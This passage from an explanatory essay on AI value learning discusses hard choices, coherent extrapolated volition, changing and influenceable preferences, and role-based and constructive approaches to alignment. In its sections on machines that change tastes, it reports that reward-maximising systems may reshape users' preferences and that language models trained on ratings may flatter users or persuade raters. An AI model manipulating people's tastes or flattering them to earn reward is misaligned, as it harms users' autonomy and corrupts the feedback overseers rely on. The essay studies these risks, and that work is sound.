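Asking the woman whether she wants cake would provide useful evidence, but her answer is also behavior, and interpreting it requires an assumption about when people report their wants correctly. A person who wants fruit and always chooses badly might also misreport what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and others in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

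Economists have compared people's choices with the values they state for the same options. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reports that most of the experiments it examines are consistent with stable preferences after allowing for random error. But when it used people's own stated values to predict their choices, the choices often looked inconsistent with stable preferences. Stated values therefore seem to be a better guide to a group than to any one member of it.

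Knowing how a person reached a choice would sometimes help to show what they value. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and judge from her strong cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way. If Alice were a program, the first version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above a half, while the second would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was below a half. Anyone who could read the program and knew what its variables stood for could tell which version it was. Nobody yet knows what the symbols in a human brain stand for, if it has any.

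Finally, the machine could keep a range of candidate reward functions without relying on any one. This works for some purposes. Rawat and Rust mention proofs that certain predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data. But if the range includes every possible reward function, caution does not help. Whatever the machine does, its loss under at least one of them is half the worst possible loss. Even letting the woman choose from a tray with both cake and fruit is not neutral, because if she wants fruit but chooses badly, she will take the cake again.

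The recent results considerably narrow the range of values that could explain a person's choices if we accept their assumptions about how people choose, but none does so from behaviour alone. Rawat and Rust add that there has been relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly.

### Hard choices

All these methods assume that a reward function exists. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that for some choices there isn't one, and Goodman (2021) sets out her argument in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. In a hard choice, each option is better in some relevant respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. The nurse may face a hard choice between her two jobs, since the hospital lets her care for very sick patients and the school would give her free evenings.

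Even if neither job is better than the other, they may not be equally good. Suppose the school offers to let her leave ten minutes earlier on Fridays, which makes the school job slightly better than it was. If the two jobs had been exactly equal, the school job should now be better than the hospital job. But she may quite reasonably think it still isn't better, in which case the jobs were not equal to begin with. Chang describes options as "on a par" when neither is better and they are not equal.

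Giving each outcome a single number cannot describe the nurse's preferences. Let h, s and s<sup>+</sup> be the values of the hospital, the school and the improved school. She ranks neither the hospital nor the school above the other, so h and s must be equal. She ranks the improved school above the school, so s<sup>+</sup> must be greater than s, and therefore greater than h. But she does not rank the improved school above the hospital. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts a similar limit on reward functions, which can encode only goals that never leave options incomparable or incommensurable.

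Perhaps one job is better and the nurse just can't tell which. Chang replies with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where all that matters is how they taste to the person choosing. Someone who has tried both knows how they taste, and may still find that adding whipped cream to the pie doesn't settle the choice. This suggests that ignorance isn't always the problem, but the example isn't conclusive, because people can be unsure even about how much they enjoy something. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that a minority of philosophers still think such difficulty always comes from ignorance.

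Chang holds that people can settle a hard choice rationally by committing themselves. Most reasons come from facts, such as the length of the journey. When those reasons leave two options on a par, a person can put her will behind some feature of one of them and so create a new reason to choose it. The nurse might decide to be someone who looks after the very sick, and this commitment would give her a reason to stay. On this view there is no fact on Monday about which job she values more, so a machine could not discover one. Her manager might still predict correctly how she will commit herself, but his prediction would not make the hospital the better job for her on Monday.

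A machine that scored the hospital at 7.1 and the school at 7.0 would advise her against the school, as if choosing it would be a mistake. Records of choices would not be enough to fix this. If 50 of 100 nurses like her chose the school, and 51 did after the improvement, the figures would fit both a hard choice and two almost equal values with some Boltzmann noise.

A machine-learning program may minimise a single number, its error, during training and still learn to describe a person in a more complicated way. Goodman's conclusion that there are hard limits on what AI can decide, because such a program has to reduce its objective to a single number, is therefore too broad.

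One richer description scores each job separately on patient care and on evenings, and allows a range of weights rather than a single weight. Suppose the nurse would accept any weighting from 50 per cent care and 50 per cent evenings to 70 per cent care and 30 per cent evenings. The comparison now also includes a rescue helicopter post.

| Job | Care | Evenings | Total with equal weights | Total with 70 per cent for care |
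|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 6 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| School | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| School, leaving earlier on Fridays | 8 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 8.36 |
| Rescue helicopter | 11 | 1 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

In this model, one job is better than another only if it has the higher total at every weighting she would accept. The improved school is better than the original school, but neither is better or worse than the hospital, which is the pattern a single number could not produce. The model can also represent her commitment. If she commits herself to patient care and drops every weighting that gives it less than two-thirds, the hospital is better than both school offers.

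The range of weights is essential. Many systems with several goals either fix the weights, which rules out hard choices from the start, or list every option that no other option beats on all the goals at once. Wang objects that such a list does not separate hard choices from easy ones. The helicopter post would be on the list because it scores highest for care, even though the nurse clearly prefers the hospital. Wang suggests identifying hard choices with an ensemble, a group of models that work together.

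A model with several values may also help a person avoid some hard choices. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, people do better if they refine their view of their options and values before acting. They may find an option that is better in every respect. For example, if the nurse asked about fixed day shifts, she might be able to keep both her patients and her evenings.

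Learning the right range of weights from choices would still require assumptions about error, for the same reasons as before. A machine that correctly identified a hard choice would also still need a way to resolve it. Wang argues that it could pick an option arbitrarily, but that to resolve the choice as people do, it would have to change its own objectives, and it is unclear whether anyone should let it. An arbitrary pick is fine when choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but it seems inappropriate for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother.

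## Learning values that change with a person's society and history

A machine that correctly learned what people value today could still serve them badly later, because values change. Suppose a hospital in 1950 had installed a machine to advise nurses on their careers, and it had learned the values of the time. If most people then thought a nurse should resign when she married, the machine would have advised married nurses to leave. If it never updated those values, it would still be giving that advice now.

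In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want after they had learned more and matured. He wrote the essay for the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied how to make such an AI safe.

### Extrapolated volition

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this would not be helping Fred by handing him box A, since Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolated volition extends this idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and "had grown up farther together".

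A person's wish to be better can overrule a present decision. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That person would be horrified by the plan, so the machine would not count it as part of what Fred wants.

The word "together" matters because people change one another's minds, so the machine would have to work out how billions of people would influence each other as they learned. It would then act only on wishes that many of them came to share, giving more weight to strong, settled wishes than to weak, confused ones. Yudkowsky would allow the procedure to be replaced or the machine to be switched off in line with people's extrapolated wishes, so that the programmers' mistakes would not bind everyone who came later.

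He accepts that the result could be bad. For example, if four-fifths of people would grow up selfish, they might vote to ignore the rest. He declined to prevent this with a list of inalienable rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

### Predicting how people would grow

If the growth of a society is computationally irreducible, a machine could find out what people would come to want only by simulating them almost step by step. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody could extrapolate humanity perfectly before running the process. A very detailed simulation also raises a moral problem, because the simulated people might be conscious. Programmers could use cruder simulations, but these would be less accurate and might be biased on certain questions, such as which simulations are conscious.

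People might also reject the result when they saw it. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. Their horror would have been a poor reason to prevent those changes. But someone horrified by a machine's prediction today can't easily tell whether it shows moral progress or a fault in the program. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it, but the judge would face the same difficulty.

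Some wishes may have no stable answer to predict. Yudkowsky imagines a person who would not want a banana if she got one, but would complain if she didn't. He calls this "muddle", and it resembles the behaviour of a contrapredictive chooser. He also thought the machine should not argue with people about its conclusions, or even show its reasoning, because people need to work out their own philosophies. If they relied on the machine for answers, it might predict only that they would ask the machine.

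As part of people's growth, the machine has to predict moral ideas that nobody has had yet, which is the difficulty Popper and MacIntyre raised. Even if a powerful machine had such an idea first, what people come to want could still depend on which ideas they meet and in what order. Yudkowsky asks how Fred, who comes from an island where nobody has heard of AI, would design one. Fred would need years of education first, and the different Freds who could result would probably write different programs. If people form their preferences by choosing, as Buchanan thought, there may be no fact about which of these Freds the machine should follow.

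Yudkowsky replies that the machine does not need a single exact answer. He uses "spread" for the range of wishes a person or a society might come to have. A machine might estimate with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with some proposal after growing up further. He thinks such an estimate might be enough for urgent decisions, but that where the spread is wide, the machine should leave options open and wait for people to decide.

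He also suggests that a warning should need less certainty than an instruction. If there is an 80 per cent chance that people in the distant future will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today, the machine should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Later in the essay he treats this rule as one people might adopt, no longer as a necessary part of the starting procedure.

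This is a reasonable answer to irreducibility, because groups are often easier to predict than their members. But a new moral idea can move a whole society at once, and then individual surprises do not cancel out. Suppose a certain argument has an even chance of catching on. If it does, 90 per cent of people will agree with a proposal, and if it doesn't, 30 per cent will. The average forecast is 60 per cent, which is far from both possible results, and including more people does not bring those results closer together. The machine would have to wait for the outcome on questions where one good argument could change many people's minds. It would also underestimate the range of possible results if it had not accounted for the argument.

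The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: it would be extremely difficult to build, and human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

### Machines that change the tastes they serve

Extrapolation treats the machine as an observer of how people would grow, but a machine that people use every day also affects how they grow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what such a machine should aim for. In their model, a person's reward function depends on θ, her "cognitive state", which includes her tastes, beliefs and moods:

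R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′)

This is the value that the person in state θ gives to an action a that changes the world from s to s′. The action may also change θ, and she may then value the same action differently. Whoever builds the machine has to decide which of her evaluations count.

Suppose someone now rates a year of chess at 6 and a year of videos at 4. Watching videos for a year would raise her rating of them to 10, and playing chess for a year would raise her rating of chess to 7. A second year of either would not change her ratings. If the machine leaves her alone, she will play chess. The machine compares two years of videos with two years of chess.

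| Tastes that count | Videos | Chess | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes in each year | 4 + 10 = 14 | 6 + 7 = 13 | Videos |
| Her tastes today | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 + 6 = 12 | Chess |
| Her tastes at the end of the plan | 10 + 10 = 20 | 7 + 7 = 14 | Videos |
| The tastes she would have had without the machine | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 + 7 = 13 | Chess |

Asking her afterwards would not settle which plan was better, because she would prefer videos after the videos (by 10 to 6) and chess after the chess (by 7 to 4).

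Carroll and colleagues argue that many existing systems resemble one or other of these measures, although their builders may never have chosen it. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time count the tastes of each moment. Under this measure, a machine may gain by first making people easier to please. Over n years, the totals are

videos: 4 + 10(n − 1)

chess: 6 + 7(n − 1)

Videos lose by 2 points over one year, win by 1 over two, and win by 25 over ten. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of tastes, where a change from one to the other is permanent. If the person would score noticeably higher on average after the change, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always cause it.

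Shorter plans help in this example, since a machine that looked only one year ahead would choose chess each time. They don't help with clickbait headlines, which get clicks now but make people trust the site less later. A machine that looks only a short way ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may avoid it.

Serving people's current preferences avoids the problem with the videos but can hold people back. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. It then encourages those habits, even if he would soon have questioned them. Serving current preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A machine that serves his original ambition urges him to become a poet and then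 to remain one.

Training language models on people's ratings of finished answers comes closer to judging each answer by the tastes people have after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why such models flatter their users, since a model can earn a good rating by persuading someone that its answer was good.

### Evidence that machines influence people

Experiments with real people support the assumption that machines can change people's minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites three. In the first, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In the second, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic facts about the person it was addressing. In the third, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories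 by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Whole platforms can have similar effects. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw in their feeds altered the emotions they expressed. In a trial before the 2018 American elections, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

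These experiments mostly concerned opinions and moods. Some measured influence only within a single session, and none followed it for more than a few months. They do not show that machines can change what a person values most, and they did not test any of the rules for deciding which tastes should count.

### The same numbers, opposite judgements

Many people would say that the machine in the chess example should let the person keep playing chess. Now suppose that she rates playing cards at 6 and learning the violin at 4, but a year of practice would make her love the violin. The figures are the same as in the chess example, yet many people would think that a teacher who encouraged her to learn the violin had helped her. Any rule that used only the figures would have to recommend both the videos and the violin, or neither.

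Carroll and colleagues make this point with another pair of examples. In the first, a machine can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would hate this beforehand, rating it at −100, but afterwards he would enjoy the material and rate it at 100. In the second, a machine can nudge a woman called Diana to exercise when she is lying tired on the couch. She rates the nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once she has more energy. The two cases are mathematically identical, but most people would object much more strongly to the first.

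Carroll and colleagues accept that their figures leave out facts that matter, such as whether the machine deceived the person, whether she could have stopped, and who profited, but they doubt that anyone could build all such facts into a reward function. Adding the videos' scores of 4 and 10 also depends on the judgement that a point next year is worth the same as a point today. If watching videos merely made her rate them more generously, so that a 10 next year was worth only 8 of today's points, the videos would total 12, less than the total for chess.

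In these terms, extrapolated volition means judging everything by one set of tastes, those of an ideally informed person. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if someone can identify the right set, but they doubt that real people could ever reach the ideal state needed to reveal it. Learning these tastes from people's present behaviour would require a correct account of their mistakes, which cannot be worked out from behaviour alone.

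Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule under which the machine may act only if its plan is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of tastes the person could come to have. This protects her from any change that one of her possible selves would regret. But in the chess example the rule permits only leaving her alone, which scores 12 by today's tastes, while any plan with a year of videos scores at most 10. It would also forbid the violin. For some machines, it isn't clear what doing nothing means. A video site, for example, has to show something when a person opens it.

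### Norms tied to social roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and the preferences change with time and context. The paper proposes that each AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

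This helps explain how the violin lessons differ from the videos. Pupils and parents expect a violin teacher to try to make a pupil love the violin. Few viewers have agreed to let a company that earns money from every minute they watch try to make them want more. Similarly, a good careers adviser would tell the nurse about pay and hours and take no secret commission from the school, whatever the adviser guessed about her preferences. The proposal also allows different standards for different machines, so no single system has to work out what all of humanity wants.

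Norms can make values harder to change, just as learned preferences can. In 1950 the agreed standards for careers advisers might have included telling married nurses to resign, and a machine that followed those standards would have made them harder to change. People would have to renegotiate the standards from time to time, and those with more money or better advocates might get their way. If the negotiators got their information from AI systems, those systems could influence the standards meant to govern them.

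Existing roles also give little guidance for some machines. No profession resembles an assistant that talks to someone every day for twenty years and remembers all of it. Even for familiar roles, no list of standards covers every case, as Turing's example of a faulty traffic light showed for rules of conduct. A machine would still need judgement to apply the standards, and someone would have to decide whether it had judged well.

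### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran keep preferences in the picture but place limits on how a machine may change them. They call their approach "constructive alignment", after the view in psychology that people build their goals by acting and dealing with others. They describe preferences as having four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and general values. A machine should try to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five limits:

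- It should not set the layers against each other. If the nurse takes extra shifts to pay for her mother's care and then has no time to see her mother, the machine should help her notice the conflict.
- She should still endorse the course of events at the end.
- It should not change her preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
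- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on change compares her expected preferences with those she would have had under some other policy, called the baseline:

Δ<sub>t</sub> = d(θ<sub>t</sub> with the machine, θ<sub>t</sub> under the baseline)

Here d measures distance. Both Δ<sub>t</sub> at each step and its total over time must stay below chosen limits. In the chess example, d could be the sum of the differences in ratings. After a year of videos, she rates chess at 6 and videos at 10. If left alone for that year, she would have rated them at 7 and 4. The distance is 1 + 6 = 7, so the videos would be allowed under a limit of 8 but not under a limit of 5.

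The same limit of 5 would forbid the violin. Kanwal and Tran can avoid this by changing the baseline to a human tutor, as they suggest for educational machines. If a human tutor would have made her love the violin as much as the machine did, the distance is zero. But whoever chooses the baseline has already decided that lessons are acceptable and videos are not. Kanwal and Tran also admit that comparison with no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

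Later endorsement is a weak safeguard against manipulation. The person who has learned to love videos endorses the two years she spent on them, so a machine could meet this requirement by changing her thoroughly enough. The other limits have to prevent that. The limit on factual beliefs seems the most useful, because it rules out deception without requiring anyone to decide which tastes are better. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier research, in which correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed what the students wanted from it. But the videos might change someone's tastes without giving her any false beliefs.

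Kanwal and Tran present the approach as a sketch and have not tested it on users. They leave open how to measure the layers, where to set the limits and which changes count as improvements.

### Consulting people again and again

A machine could keep asking people what they value, treat each answer as provisional, and change its aims when they change their minds. This resembles Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open, but it doesn't require the machine to predict how people will grow.

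Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, used a mathematical model to study what happens when an assistant updates too slowly. It has three main quantities: V is what a user values, M is the assistant's model of those values, and E is the set of values that would best suit the user's changing society. They change at these rates:

rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

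The assistant pulls the user towards its picture of her, with strength α. Experience of society pulls her towards E, with strength w. The assistant updates its picture at speed λ. If society changes at a steady pace, the user eventually follows it with a constant delay:

delay = (α + λ) / (λw)

With the simulations' standard settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the delay is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone with no assistant. If the assistant's pull is five times as strong, the delay is 120 steps. If the assistant instead learns five times as fast, the delay is only 24 steps, so updating more often removes most of the delay the assistant adds.

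Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users whose society changed suddenly. Users with a weak pull from their assistants adapted quickly, but those with a strong pull stayed far from the new values. They kept using the assistants heavily, because users in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

The slowing effect follows from the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past values. The model therefore shows how large the effect could be if they do, but it isn't evidence that they do. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, but their measure of success counts it as a loss. If a society were becoming crueller, for example, a delay would protect people from its new values.

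Faster updating has a drawback, because people's answers vary even when their values have not changed. Some of the survey answers in Park's study changed within two weeks. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow "legitimate" changes in a person's moral judgements, such as those that reflect well-formed preferences, and that people will trust it less if it misses them. It also argues that the AI should ignore other changes, for example when the person did not consider all the information. The paper suggests reweighting people's answers to allow for real change, and using training methods that tolerate noise when the variation is random. Choosing between these remedies requires knowing why the answers changed.

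Consultation does not prevent manipulation either. If a person has watched a year of videos and a machine then asks what she wants, she will ask for more videos. Carroll and colleagues make the same objection to periodic retraining, because a person whose preferences a machine has already changed may ask to stay as she is. Consulting her before the change would help, but only if someone foresaw that the videos would change her.

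A machine that never settles may also prevent people from finishing anything. Suppose the nurse begins a three-year course, and a machine asks her every month whether she wants to continue. If she has a one in ten chance of a bad month in which she says no, and each month is independent of the others, the chance that she never says no is

0.9<sup>36</sup> ≈ 0.02

If the machine withdraws her at the first no, she will almost certainly not finish. If it waits for two in a row, her chance of finishing rises to about 72 per cent, but the machine will take a month longer to respond when she really has changed her mind. That delay may be worth accepting for a course, but the machine can't wait that long on the school's offer, because she has to reply by Friday.
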